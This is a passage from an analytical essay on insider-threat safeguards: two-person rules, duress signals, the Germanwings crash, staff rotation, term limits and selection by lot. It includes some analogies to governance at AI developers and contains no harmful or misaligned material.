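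Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined how much shirking would matter. In Sagan's example, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard reduces everyone's individual chance by 15 percentage points. If n guards each have a chance e of success, and their failures are otherwise independent:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

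The table applies this formula to Sagan's assumption and to two milder ones that Bunn proposed, in which each new guard makes the others a fixed percentage less effective than they were before.

| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
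| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99.5% |

Even on Sagan's assumption, a second guard helps, though the pair falls short of the 94% that two fully attentive guards would achieve, and a third guard adds nothing. On the mildest assumption, every extra guard in the table helps. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed how strong the effect is, and suggested measuring it in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already hold.

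He also gave reasons to want more guards. A small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and one traitor does more damage among five guards than among 20. Russia's nuclear weapons guards used a three-person rule.

Blind checks reduce the temptation to rely on a colleague. A second nurse can calculate the dose before seeing the first nurse's answer. At an AI developer, two engineers could separately enter the approved destination for a copy of the model weights from the original request, and the system could block the transfer if their entries didn't match. Neither check would help if the original prescription or request was wrong.

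Managers can also plant mistakes and count how many the checkers catch. This gives them a failure rate, which they can't get from a list of signatures. But people who know they are being tested will pay more attention than usual, and anyone who plants a false drug label or transfer request has to remove it before it causes harm.

### Threats to families and careers

The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland designed its vault to open only if two managers worked together. In 2004, thieves dressed as police officers went to the homes of two managers and took their families hostage. The managers helped them steal £26 million. Bunn and Sagan use the case to show that vetting cannot prevent someone from acting to protect their family. The same threat made both managers comply, so neither had to be dishonest for the theft to succeed.

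Attackers can do this only if they know whose families to threaten. If a bank draws two of ten managers at random on the morning of each opening, thieves who have already seized two managers' families have only a one-in-45 chance that those two will be drawn. But they could wait until after the draw or bribe someone to reveal the result.

A duress signal lets someone appear to cooperate while calling for help. For example, a manager might enter a special code that opens the outer door as usual but silently alerts the police. The vault could then impose a delay that neither manager can cancel, giving the police time to arrive. But an attacker with inside knowledge may recognise the code, and a manager whose child is being held hostage may be too frightened to use it.

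False alarms are another problem. Suppose staff enter codes 10,000 times a year and use the duress code by mistake once in 2,000 entries, causing five false alarms a year. If a real kidnapping happens once in 50 years, the police will answer about 250 false alarms for each real one.

A new detection system at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters passed through four fences and set off several alarms, but nobody checked until the three had spent some time hammering on the wall of a building that held weapons-grade uranium.

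A superior can pressure both people without breaking the law. If one executive controls both their promotions, each has a reason to approve what that executive wants. The Russian factory director who had his staff falsify customs forms relied on this kind of pressure.

Separate reporting lines help. The second person can work for a different manager, who sets their pay and hears any complaint about a refusal. But all reporting lines in a company usually meet at the chief executive, so a control over the chief executive needs someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as a board committee or an outside custodian with a fixed term. Even then, an outsider who wants their contract renewed may avoid conflict.

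### Many people carrying out one order

Military staff use codes to confirm that a launch order comes from the president before they pass it to the launch crews, and the crews check only that the order is authentic. Officers might refuse, especially if they thought the order was illegal, but the procedure doesn't require anyone besides the president to approve the launch.

The system also limits how much one crew's refusal can achieve. A Minuteman squadron has five launch centres, and votes from any two can launch its missiles. If each crew independently had a 50% chance of withholding its vote, at least two would still vote to launch 81% of the time. If that chance were 80%, at least two would vote to launch 26% of the time.

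A serious argument for this design is that an enemy attack could destroy several launch centres within half an hour, and a president who needed someone else's consent might not get it in time. The argument is much weaker when the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons, because the president would usually have longer to decide.

Reformers have suggested requiring the secretary of defense and the attorney general to approve any first use of nuclear weapons. That would add two people to the decision itself, but the president appoints both and can dismiss them. Congressional leaders would be more independent but harder to reach quickly. Opponents argue that the Constitution gives the president command of the armed forces.

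An AI developer could easily copy this weakness. If two engineers must approve every transfer of model weights, but check only that the chief executive requested it, the company still depends on the chief executive's judgement alone.

### Disagreeing with a superior

People can also defer to rank even when the rules give them the right to object. In 1977 a KLM captain at Tenerife began his take-off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether another aircraft was still on the runway, but the captain dismissed the question and continued. The two aircraft collided, and 583 people died.

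The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 serious airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 involving crew errors. The captain was flying the aircraft in more than 80% of them, although captains and first officers usually take turns. First officers may find it harder to correct a captain than captains do to correct a first officer. Captains may also take the controls more often in difficult conditions, which would partly explain the pattern.

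Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience in the 1960s offer more direct evidence on how a partner affects someone under orders. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were in fact fake. In one standard version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest level. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, only four of 40 went to the highest level. But when an actor operated the shock switch and the participant only helped with other tasks, 37 of 40 stayed to the end.

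A partner who refuses can therefore make it much easier to refuse, and a partner who does the worst part can make it easier to go along. Some participants may have suspected that the shocks were fake. The groups were also small, but a difference as large as 26 versus four is unlikely to be due to chance.

Airlines now train junior pilots to challenge a captain, and captains to listen. Organisations with more time to decide can ask for the junior person's opinion first, or collect both decisions before either person sees the other's. Otherwise the senior person's view may settle the matter before the junior person has spoken.

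Secret votes protect people from retaliation only if the group is large enough. When two people must both agree and the proposal fails, anyone who voted for it knows the other person refused. If five of seven must agree, a failed vote doesn't reveal who refused. But a chief executive who can dismiss all seven may still ask each of them how they voted.

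## Germanwings Flight 9525: pilot screening and the two-person cockpit

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew it into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The BEA, France's air accident authority, reconstructed the case in its *Final Report* (2016). The co-pilot, who was 27, had passed a demanding selection process, held a valid medical certificate and worked beside a second pilot who could normally have stopped him.

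### A medical certificate that depended on self-reporting

In 2008 Lufthansa, which owns Germanwings, used tests of ability and personality to select 384 of 6,530 applicants for pilot training, including the co-pilot. He received an unrestricted medical certificate in April, but by August he had severe depression with suicidal thoughts. He suspended his training in November and took antidepressants from January to July 2009.

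Lufthansa's medical centre refused to renew Andreas Lubitz's medical certificate while he was ill with depression. In July 2009 his psychiatrist declared him "entirely healthy", and a psychiatrist working for the centre recommended certifying him based on reports from the doctors who had treated him. His new certificate carried a condition that it would become invalid if the depression returned.

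The condition didn't require regular psychiatric assessments or more frequent examinations. The centre's examiners knew his history, but they assessed his mental health through ordinary conversation and observation, and nothing he said worried them. If he relapsed between examinations, the system relied on him to report it.

The co-pilot had strong financial reasons not to admit a relapse. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his share of the training costs. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, a company insurance policy would have paid him €58,799, enough to clear the loan but not to replace his income. In December 2014 he wrote that the condition on his certificate was making it hard to buy more insurance. The condition was meant as a safeguard, but it increased the financial loss he faced if he admitted a relapse.

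### What his doctors knew

The co-pilot passed his last medical examination in July 2014. In December he began to complain of poor sleep and of vision problems for which several eye specialists found no physical cause. BEA lists what followed in early 2015.

| Date | What his doctors did | What Germanwings knew |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | One signed him off work for eight days, and another referred him to a psychotherapist and psychiatrist | It did not receive the sick note |
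| 24 February | His psychiatrist prescribed an antidepressant | Only that he was on sick leave |
| 10 March | A doctor suspected psychosis and referred him for hospital treatment | Nothing |
| 12 March | The same doctor signed him off work for 19 days | It did not receive the sick note |
| 16 March | His psychiatrist prescribed another antidepressant and sleeping medication | Only that he was on sick leave |
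| 18 March | Another doctor signed him off work for five days | He was on sick leave until 22 March |

The sick note of 12 March covered the day of the crash, but the co-pilot withheld it from the airline and returned to work on 23 March. He flew on 35 days between December and the crash, and none of the pilots who flew with him reported a concern. Germanwings employed about 780 pilots, and a pilot might fly with the same colleague only a few times, so subtle changes in a colleague are hard to notice.

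None of his doctors told the airline or the authorities. German doctors who break confidentiality can go to prison for up to a year. The law makes an exception for averting "imminent danger", but it doesn't define the term for pilots. BEA thinks the doctors probably assumed he would stay at home. It couldn't ask them, because they used their right to refuse an interview.

Canada, Israel and Norway require doctors to report pilots whose health threatens public safety. A similar duty in Germany might well have prevented this crash, because a doctor suspected psychosis two weeks before it. But some pilots would respond by avoiding doctors or hiding their occupation. The duty also would not address value drift, which may produce no symptoms that would lead someone to see a doctor.

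### A door that only the person inside could open

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could withstand gunfire and forced entry. On this aircraft, someone outside could enter a code to sound a buzzer in the cockpit, and a pilot would then unlock the door or keep it locked. A separate emergency code unlocked the door for five seconds if nobody in the cockpit responded within 15 seconds, so that the crew could reach a pilot who had collapsed. But a conscious pilot could refuse entry by moving a switch to "lock", which also disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could do this repeatedly.

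The captain left the cockpit at about 10:30 a.m. local time. Twenty-nine seconds after the door opened to let him out, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. About four minutes after leaving, the captain asked to be let back in. The recorder later picked up knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened, and violent blows. Air traffic controllers called repeatedly but got no answer. The descent lasted just over ten minutes.

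On the outbound flight that morning, the co-pilot had also set the selected altitude to 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit, which BEA says may have been a rehearsal. The autopilot settings kept these selections from affecting the aircraft's path, and French controllers' screens didn't yet display selected altitudes.

Regulators had assumed that an attacker would come from outside the cockpit. If the crew could have overridden the lock from the cabin, a hijacker could have forced a crew member to do it. BEA considered fingerprint readers, a key that a departing pilot would carry, and a reinforced door placed behind the toilet, so that a pilot could use the toilet without leaving the secure area. That door would have kept the captain on the same side as the co-pilot, but passengers would have lost a toilet. BEA recommended none of these designs because it judged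 that they either weakened security or added cost for little security benefit, and that hijacking remained the greater threat.

### Why the annual examination missed him

The co-pilot's symptoms began about five months after his last examination, and his certificate was valid until August 2015. Even a well-timed examination might have missed them. The specialists BEA consulted generally agreed that sudden psychosis is rare and its onset unpredictable. Some illnesses come and go, so an examination can fall between episodes, and patients can hide symptoms. Most of the specialists opposed extensive psychiatric testing of every pilot, partly because it would ground healthy pilots while they waited for the results.

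The BEA recommended that regulators set conditions for following up pilots with a history of mental illness. A psychiatric review every six months would have fallen in late January 2015, when the co-pilot was already seeing doctors. It would have given an examiner a chance to find his illness, though he could still have concealed it.

The usual limit on medical risk also made less sense for this kind of illness. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, starts from a target of one fatal accident in ten million flying hours. It allows a tenth of that risk to come from pilots, and a tenth of the pilots' share to come from illness, which leaves one in a billion per hour. It then relaxes the limit tenfold, because only about a tenth of a flight is critical, and a hundredfold, because a second pilot should fail to take over no more than once in 100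 cases. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so:

acceptable chance of incapacitation per year = 10⁻⁹ × 10 × 100 × 10⁴ = 10⁻², or 1%

This "1% rule" works for a heart attack because the other pilot can take over, but a pilot who wants to crash can wait until the other pilot leaves or fight for the controls. BEA therefore argued that the limit for disorders that could lead to a deliberate crash should be at least 100 times stricter, or 0.01%. The rule also assumes that incapacitation is dangerous only in critical phases of flight. A pilot can crash deliberately in any phase, so removing that assumption too would give 0.001%.

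It would be hard to show that a group of pilots met such a limit. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 0.01%, a regulator would need records covering about 30,000 pilot-years with no cases. An Australian study that BEA describes compared 481 certificate holders who had been prescribed antidepressants with a matched group. The first group had 18 accidents and the second had 15, an insignificant difference. That is reassuring about ordinary accidents, but even if all 481 had flown throughout the study's 11.5 years, they would have provided only about 5,500 pilot-years.

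### What pilots admit anonymously

Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues (2016), in *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts*, surveyed airline pilots anonymously between April and December 2015. Of the 1,848 who answered a standard depression questionnaire, 233 (12.6%) reached the threshold for depression. Seventy-five (4.1%) had recently had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, and 49 of them had flown for an airline in the past month.

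The questionnaire flagged 12.6% of the pilots as depressed, but the share who had clinical depression may be lower. Wu and colleagues report that the questionnaire correctly identifies 88% of people with depression and 88% of people without it. If it worked equally well on pilots, it would wrongly flag 12% of those who weren't depressed, and the true share with depression would be below 1%. If it wrongly flagged only 5%, the true share would be about 9%. The pilots were also volunteers, so they may not represent the profession.

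Later surveys found similar or higher rates. *The Association of Sleep Duration and Sleep Quality With Depression and Anxiety*, a study of Chinese pilots, cites rates of 17.2% in Australia and 18.0% in Europe at a comparable threshold. But in a New Zealand survey that wasn't anonymous, fewer than 2% of pilots reported depression, according to *Mental health of airline pilots in France*. The New Zealand researchers acknowledged their figure was probably too low, because pilots risked being disqualified from flying. The surveys also asked different questions.

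Suicidal thoughts are also far more common than deliberate crashes. If the 4.1% applied to all of the world's roughly 140,000 airline pilots, about 5,700 would have had such thoughts in a given fortnight. As with screening for spies, the base rate is so low that nearly all the pilots flagged by a screen for such thoughts would never crash an aircraft.

Two American studies suggest that pilots avoid care or hide it:

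- An American advisory service reviewed calls between 1992 and 1997 from 1,200 pilots whose doctors had diagnosed depression and advised medication. About 60% said they would refuse it and keep flying, and about 15% planned to take it without telling the regulator. Only 25% planned to take sick leave for treatment.
- Researchers found antidepressants in the bodies of 61 pilots killed in American civil aviation accidents between 1990 and 2001. Only seven had reported a disqualifying psychological condition, and three of those had reported the drug.

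The BEA reports both findings. The callers had asked for advice about their certificates, so they were probably more worried than most pilots. *Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety* summarises later American research, which also found that military and other pilots avoided or delayed medical care because they feared being grounded. Nuclear workers who must report their own illnesses have a similar reason to avoid doctors.

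### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent precautions. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually come in.

A two-person cockpit rule might have saved Flight 9525. An attendant could have unlocked the door for the captain, who would then have had several minutes to stop the descent. The BEA suggests that another person's presence might also have interrupted the co-pilot's narrow, suicidal thinking. But he could have overpowered the attendant, or waited until the aircraft was close to the ground and the captain had no time to react.

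Earlier cases show the limits of a second person. The table gives the official accounts as BEA summarises them.

| Crash | Deaths | What investigators reported | Second person in the cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines, 1982 | 24 | A captain with schizophrenia pushed the nose down on approach | The co-pilot tried to pull up and failed |
| Royal Air Maroc, 1994 | 44 | The captain deliberately flew towards the ground | The co-pilot could not stop him |
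| SilkAir, 1997 | 104 | Investigators found no technical fault that could explain the crash | Not stated |
| Air Botswana, 1999 | 1 | A pilot whose licence had been revoked for medical reasons crashed deliberately | None, as he was alone on board |
| EgyptAir, 1999 | 217 | A relief co-pilot pushed the nose down, for unknown reasons | The captain returned and failed to regain control |
| LAM Mozambique, 2013 | 33 | Someone set the autopilot to descend while the captain was alone | None, and the recorder picked up knocking |

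An EASA task force recommended in July 2015 that airlines keep the two-person rule and evaluate it after a year. A year was too short to tell whether the rule worked. Counting Germanwings, there had been seven deliberate or possibly deliberate crashes in about 35 years, or one every five years. At that rate, a year would have about an 82% chance of passing without one even if the rule had no effect.

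In 2016 EASA let airlines decide whether to keep the two-person rule after assessing their own risks, and Lufthansa's airlines dropped it the following year. They argued that it didn't make flying safer and that opening the door more often created risks of its own. German unions for pilots and cabin crew had already suggested abolishing it in 2015. The extra person could also be dangerous. In October 2023 an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit of an Alaska Airlines flight tried to disable its engines, although the crew landed safely. But the case for dropping the rule rested more on plausible risks than on recorded harm, because the EASA task force had found no reported incidents involving cabin crew in the cockpit, even though airlines in many countries already used the rule.

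### Assessment, support and lost income

European rules adopted in 2018 require airlines to have pilots assessed psychologically before they start flying passengers, and to give them access to a support programme. These requirements probably would not have changed this case. The co-pilot had passed personality tests in 2008, and by the time he started flying for Germanwings in 2014 he appeared to have recovered. His airline already offered confidential peer support through the Mayday Foundation, which helped 300 to 400 German airline pilots a year, but BEA found no record that he had used it.

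Support programmes may still help pilots with milder problems, who are much more numerous, but the programmes rely on pilots recognising that they need help. According to *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'.

Before the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had tried to reduce pilots' fear of disclosure by letting some fly on approved antidepressants under medical supervision. In 2024 one of its advisory committees recommended that pilots be able to disclose mental health conditions without punishment, and that the FAA reconsider what they must report about talking therapy. Such changes might have encouraged the co-pilot to come forward in December 2014, but they would not have let him keep flying in March 2015. International guidance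 requires pilots on antidepressants to have been on a stable dose for at least four weeks, and his psychiatrist had changed his prescriptions eight days before the crash. The guidance also excludes anyone with suicidal thoughts or a history of psychotic symptoms.

BEA tried to address the remaining problem, the loss of his career, by recommending that airlines reduce the financial damage to pilots who become unfit. It cited the French electricity company EDF, which offers unfit nuclear workers another post at the same salary. EDF's doctors believed that this made employees willing to report illness, though they gave no figures. BEA also warned against adopting only some of its recommendations, because more pilots might avoid treatment if doctors had to report unfit pilots and those pilots still lost their income.

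A guaranteed salary would have removed one of the co-pilot's reasons to hide his illness. But he would still have lost the work he had trained for since he was 20, and the illness may already have left him unable to judge whether he was fit to fly.

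## Rotation, term limits and selection by lot

Unlike most of the checks described so far, rotation, term limits and selection by lot don't require anyone to notice a problem in a person or refuse to go along with it. An organisation moves people between posts on a schedule, removes them on a fixed date or picks them at random, whether or not they are honest.

### Why corrupt bargains need a future

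A firm that bribes a customs officer can't sue her if she takes the money and inspects the cargo anyway. She keeps her side of the bargain mainly because she wants the next bribe. Suppose that cheating the firm would gain her g today, that the firm would then never bribe her again, and that each lost deal would cost her L. If the chance of another deal after each one is δ, she can expect δ/(1 − δ) more deals. Cheating the firm therefore pays when:

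g > L × δ / (1 − δ)

Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested this idea with a game in which students played firms and officials. An official earned 36 talers, the game's currency, in a round without a bribe. If a firm paid her a bribe of six talers, she earned 48 by doing the firm a favour and 54 by keeping the bribe and doing nothing. Here g is 6 and L is 12, so keeping the bribe and doing nothing pays if the chance of another deal is below one in three.

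By this reasoning, a five-year posting does little to disrupt a bargain between an officer and an importer who meet every week, at least until the posting is nearly over. Randomly assigning an officer to each shipment could disrupt it immediately. An AI developer could likewise randomly assign a security reviewer to each request for access to model weights, so that no team could count on getting a friendly one.

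### Abbink's bribery experiment

In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official up to nine talers. The official could then make a decision that gave the firm 20 extra talers but cost each of 16 other players three. Accepting the offer, which the instructions did not call a bribe, carried a 0.3% chance that the firm and the official would both lose all their earnings.

Abbink had 54 students play firms and officials in a bribery game, rematching them at random every round, and compared them with 36 students who had played in fixed pairs in an earlier experiment. Rotation cut the average bribe offered by 44%, from 2.93 talers to 1.65. The share of rounds in which officials made the harmful decision fell by two-thirds, from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials who took a bribe were also less likely to return the favour.

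Later experiments had mostly similar results. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (Špalek, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to repaying bribes. Rotation didn't reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them.

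Rotation probably reduces bribery less in a real office than in Abbink's game, where players couldn't recognise each other or ask around. An importer can ask other importers which officers take bribes. If a whole customs post is corrupt, a departing officer can introduce clients to the next officer.

### What happens in real customs offices

Bergin (2023), in *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, reviewed the research on customs staff and found little field evidence for rotation, with almost all the support coming from economic models and laboratory experiments. Moldova's customs service moved 168 people in the second half of 2002. After it replaced 80% of the staff at its office in the city of Cahul, the office reportedly collected more revenue in a week than in the previous month. That figure comes from the service itself and covers one week at one office.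 In a survey of 107 customs workers in Kenya, 70% agreed that rotation had increased revenue, which shows only that most of them believed it worked.

Many governments use rotation anyway. A study of border agencies in 23 EU countries found that 75% had a rotation policy, most often every five years. Estonia and Lithuania required only senior officials to rotate, while Poland and Bulgaria exempted senior officials, who can do the most damage.

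Rotation can also make corruption worse if managers apply it unfairly. Some European agencies used transfers to punish petty corruption, and a manager with that power could transfer an honest officer for reporting a colleague. A fixed schedule or a random draw would make such retaliation harder.

### Term limits and the last term

A term limit restricts how much power a person can accumulate and how long the position can change them. At the rate of drift in the earlier cumulative-sum example, someone would change by only about 0.5 standard deviations in a four-year term and would typically leave before the test raised an alarm. But if the whole organisation has drifted, it may choose a successor who shares its new standards. A powerful leader may also get the limit repealed, as Xi Jinping did in 2018, when China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency.

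Evidence from Italian towns suggests that long tenure does harm. Coviello and Gagliarducci, in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, compared towns where the mayor had narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor had narrowly lost. They also used a 1993 reform that gave some mayors the chance to serve an extra term. Where mayors stayed longer, fewer firms bid for public contracts, the work cost more, and the same firms won repeatedly. The higher costs are more consistent with collusion than with mayors returning to firms that do good work.

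A different problem with term limits is that officials may be more corrupt in their last term. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) studied Brazilian mayors, who can serve only two terms in a row. The federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited their spending of federal money. In 476 municipalities, corruption affected 5.5% of the audited funds under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. The gap was 2.7 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the mayors and between their municipalities.

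The explanation resembles the customs officer's calculation. A corrupt mayor steals less in his first term if another term is worth more to him than what he could steal now. In his last term he can't run again, so he no longer has that reason to limit his stealing. Experience could also explain part of the gap, since second-term mayors have had longer to learn how to steal. The gap remained when Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had held political office before, but they couldn't rule out learning entirely.

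They found little difference between first-term and second-term mayors in places with local media or public prosecutors. In places without local media, the gap was nine percentage points. Outside scrutiny may therefore replace some of the discipline that a last term removes. A company with a term-limited chief executive could audit the executive's final year with special care and hold back part of their pay until the audit is complete.

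### Athens, Venice and Basel

Classical Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, including the council of 500 citizens that prepared business for the assembly. Councillors served for a year, and nobody could serve more than twice. Athenians also vetted office-holders before they started and checked their accounts when they left. Generals needed military skill, so Athenians elected them and could re-elect them. By the later fourth century BC, officials assigned jurors to courts by lot on the morning of a trial, so litigants had almost no time to bribe the jurors.

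Venice combined lots with votes to choose its doge, the head of state. Under the procedure it adopted in 1268, officials first drew 30 members of the Great Council by lot and then reduced them to nine.

| Who remained after the lot | What they voted for |
|---|---|
| 9 of the 30 | A new group of 40 |
| 12 of the 40 | A new group of 25 |
| 9 of the 25 | A new group of 45 |
| 11 of the 45 | A final group of 41 |
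| All 41, without another lot | The doge, who needed at least 25 votes |

A family that wanted to buy the election could not know early on whom to pay, and the votes gave members a chance to favour competent people. But the doge served for life, and the procedure did not address how power might change him. To guard against that, Venice made him swear to written limits on his powers and had councillors present when he opened official letters.

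*How to prevent leadership hubris?*, by Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, describes how the University of Basel combined vetting and lots to appoint professors. Powerful families had come to influence these appointments. From 1718, the university first decided which candidates were qualified. If two or three were, it chose between them by lot. If there were more, it split the electors into three groups by lot, each group nominated one candidate by secret vote, and a final lot decided among the nominees. An AI developer could fill a safety post this way without risking an incompetent appointment, if it could find several qualified candidates.

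### Do random leaders behave better?

Berger and colleagues tested a version of the Basel method on 864 students in groups of six. The students answered general-knowledge questions and estimated how many they had got right. In some groups the top scorer became leader. In others, the researchers drew the leader by lot from the top three scorers or from all six members. The leader then divided a sum of money. An equal split gave everyone 210 units, while the most selfish option gave the leader 370 and each of the others 10.

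The table counts leaders who chose either of the two most selfish options. Leaders were classed as overconfident if they had overestimated their own scores. The last two columns follow from the study's regression results.

| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lot among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
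| Lot among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Berger and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the partial lottery greatly reduced selfish choices. They had predicted this, because winning a contest may confirm an overconfident person's belief in their own superiority. But leaders who were not overconfident behaved worse under the partial lottery, and the two effects almost cancelled out. The researchers treat the effect on these leaders as outside their question. An organisation choosing a leader would care about both effects, unless it already knew that its candidates were overconfident. People who seek great power may often be overconfident, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

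Leaders chosen by partial lottery were also less competent than top scorers. They answered about 3.5 more questions correctly than the rest of their group, compared with almost seven more for top scorers. Each leader made a single decision about small sums, minutes after being appointed, so the results are weak evidence of how people behave after years in power.

*Inspecting the emperor's clothes* (Haslam, McGarty and colleagues, 1998) found that groups with a randomly chosen leader solved a survival problem better than groups that had chosen a leader systematically or had none. Haslam and colleagues suggest that systematically selected leaders may assert their superiority and weaken the group's sense of shared purpose. In a later guessing experiment, *The strength of weak leaders* (2019), teams with randomly chosen leaders did no worse than other teams. These tasks required little specialist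 knowledge, so the results don't show that a randomly chosen engineer could safely run an AI laboratory.

### How likely a random panel is to be corrupt

A lot is more useful for a panel than for a single leader, because a few bad members can be outvoted. Suppose that a share p of a large pool is corrupt. A panel of three has a corrupt majority if two or three of its members are corrupt:

chance of a corrupt majority = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

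If p is 10%, this is 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%. The same method gives the figures for a panel of nine, where five corrupt members are enough.

| Share of the pool that is corrupt | Corrupt majority on a panel of three | Corrupt majority on a panel of nine | At least one corrupt member among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% | 61% |
| 30% | 22% | 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | Over 99.9% |

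A larger panel protects the vote only while most of the pool is honest. If most people in an AI company accept something dangerous, a larger panel drawn from its staff is more likely to accept it than a smaller one. The pool should therefore include outsiders.

The last column matters for secrets, because one corrupt member can leak everything the panel sees, even though that member can't decide a vote among nine. A panel that rules on the use of a dangerous AI system should therefore see no more technical detail than it needs.

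### The costs for AI

Few people understand the most capable AI systems well enough to protect or audit them, and rotation increases the number of people who have had dangerous knowledge. Suppose a developer needs five people who know how to bypass its security. If it replaces all five every two years, 25 people will have had that knowledge after ten years. If each has a 1% chance of ever revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 22%, compared with about 5% for a permanent team. The developer can change its keys and procedures when people leave, but they will still know how to build a model.

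Newcomers also depend on permanent staff. In Athens, publicly owned slaves kept records and tested coins while the magistrates changed every year. A citizen panel on AI would learn about the risks from whoever briefed it, so a company that controlled the briefing could influence the decision without bribing anyone. Panel members would need the right to call their own experts and to question staff without managers present.

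The calculation above also leaves out anyone who turns corrupt after the draw. Once an attacker knows the nine names, they need to bribe or threaten only five people. Athens dealt with this by drawing jurors on the day of the trial, but a panel that has to understand an AI system may need weeks to prepare. One compromise would be to train a large pool in advance and draw the panel just before it votes.

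### Citizen panels and fixed terms in AI governance

Existing citizen panels on AI have mostly been advisory. Belgium convened 60 randomly selected citizens in 2024 to discuss European AI policy. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. Exercises like these can show what the public wants, but they don't give participants the power to stop a chief executive.

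The public might resist giving such a panel real authority. In 2021 Swiss voters rejected, by about two to one, a proposal to choose federal judges by lot from candidates approved by an expert committee. People may accept a randomly chosen jury for one case more readily than a randomly chosen official with lasting power. A first AI panel could therefore decide a single narrow question, such as whether an executive may override a particular safety control.

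Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the company's directors, would serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who performs badly. But a trustee who wants another year has a reason to avoid offending the others, and if trustees can keep re-electing one another, the same group could stay for a long time and change together. One longer, non-renewable term would avoid both problems, but trustees would no longer have the prospect of reappointment as a reason to behave well.

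## Whether to select for obedience or for willingness to refuse

A principal usually has to act through other people, as a president does through officers and a chief executive does through engineers. Whoever selects these people wants them to carry out valid orders reliably. But staff who will refuse an unlawful order are one of the few checks on the person who gives it.

### Two officers who admitted doubts

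In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to join a US missile crew. He asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the class. He told a board of inquiry that his oath allowed him to carry out only lawful orders, and the Air Force replied that he had no "need to know" how to recognise one. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that he had to leave the Air Force after two years of appeals and became a lorry driver.

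Hering had not said he would refuse to launch, and he was not the only person worried about the president. James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, was reportedly so concerned about Richard Nixon's behaviour that he told subordinates to check any unusual orders with him first.

Captain Larry Tilley, whom the Air Force had assigned to missile duty against his wishes, went further than Hering. In January 1981 he said he had a moral objection to using nuclear weapons offensively. After he was told in a briefing that an unprovoked first strike would be contrary to American policy, he said he could turn the key on a valid order. The Air Force still decertified him under the Personnel Reliability Program and later discharged him.

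The US Claims Court (1989) ruled that Tilley's discharge broke Air Force regulations. The programme required officers to report their doubts, so discharging those who did would teach others to keep quiet. But the court left the Air Force free to keep Tilley off missile crews, because it thought a launch officer could not attach personal conditions to an authentic order.

An Air Force official defended the discharge by citing 49 similar ones between 1979 and 1985. That figure leaves out anyone who moved to other work or never mentioned their doubts. Suppose 10 of 100 trainees have serious doubts and five of them admit it. After the Air Force removes those five, the remaining 95 include five who chose to hide their doubts. The screen makes the crews somewhat more obedient, but it also removes the doubters most willing to speak up.

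### Petrov and Arkhipov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the system reported five American missile launches. He judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: a real attack would have involved many more missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground-based radar showed nothing unusual.

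The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear strike, noted in the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, is probably too strong. He could neither order nor approve a launch, and the alarm went automatically to higher levels of command, where others would probably have recognised the error. Soviet forces also planned to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before firing. Petrov still made a good decision under pressure, without knowing what his superiors would do if he got it wrong.

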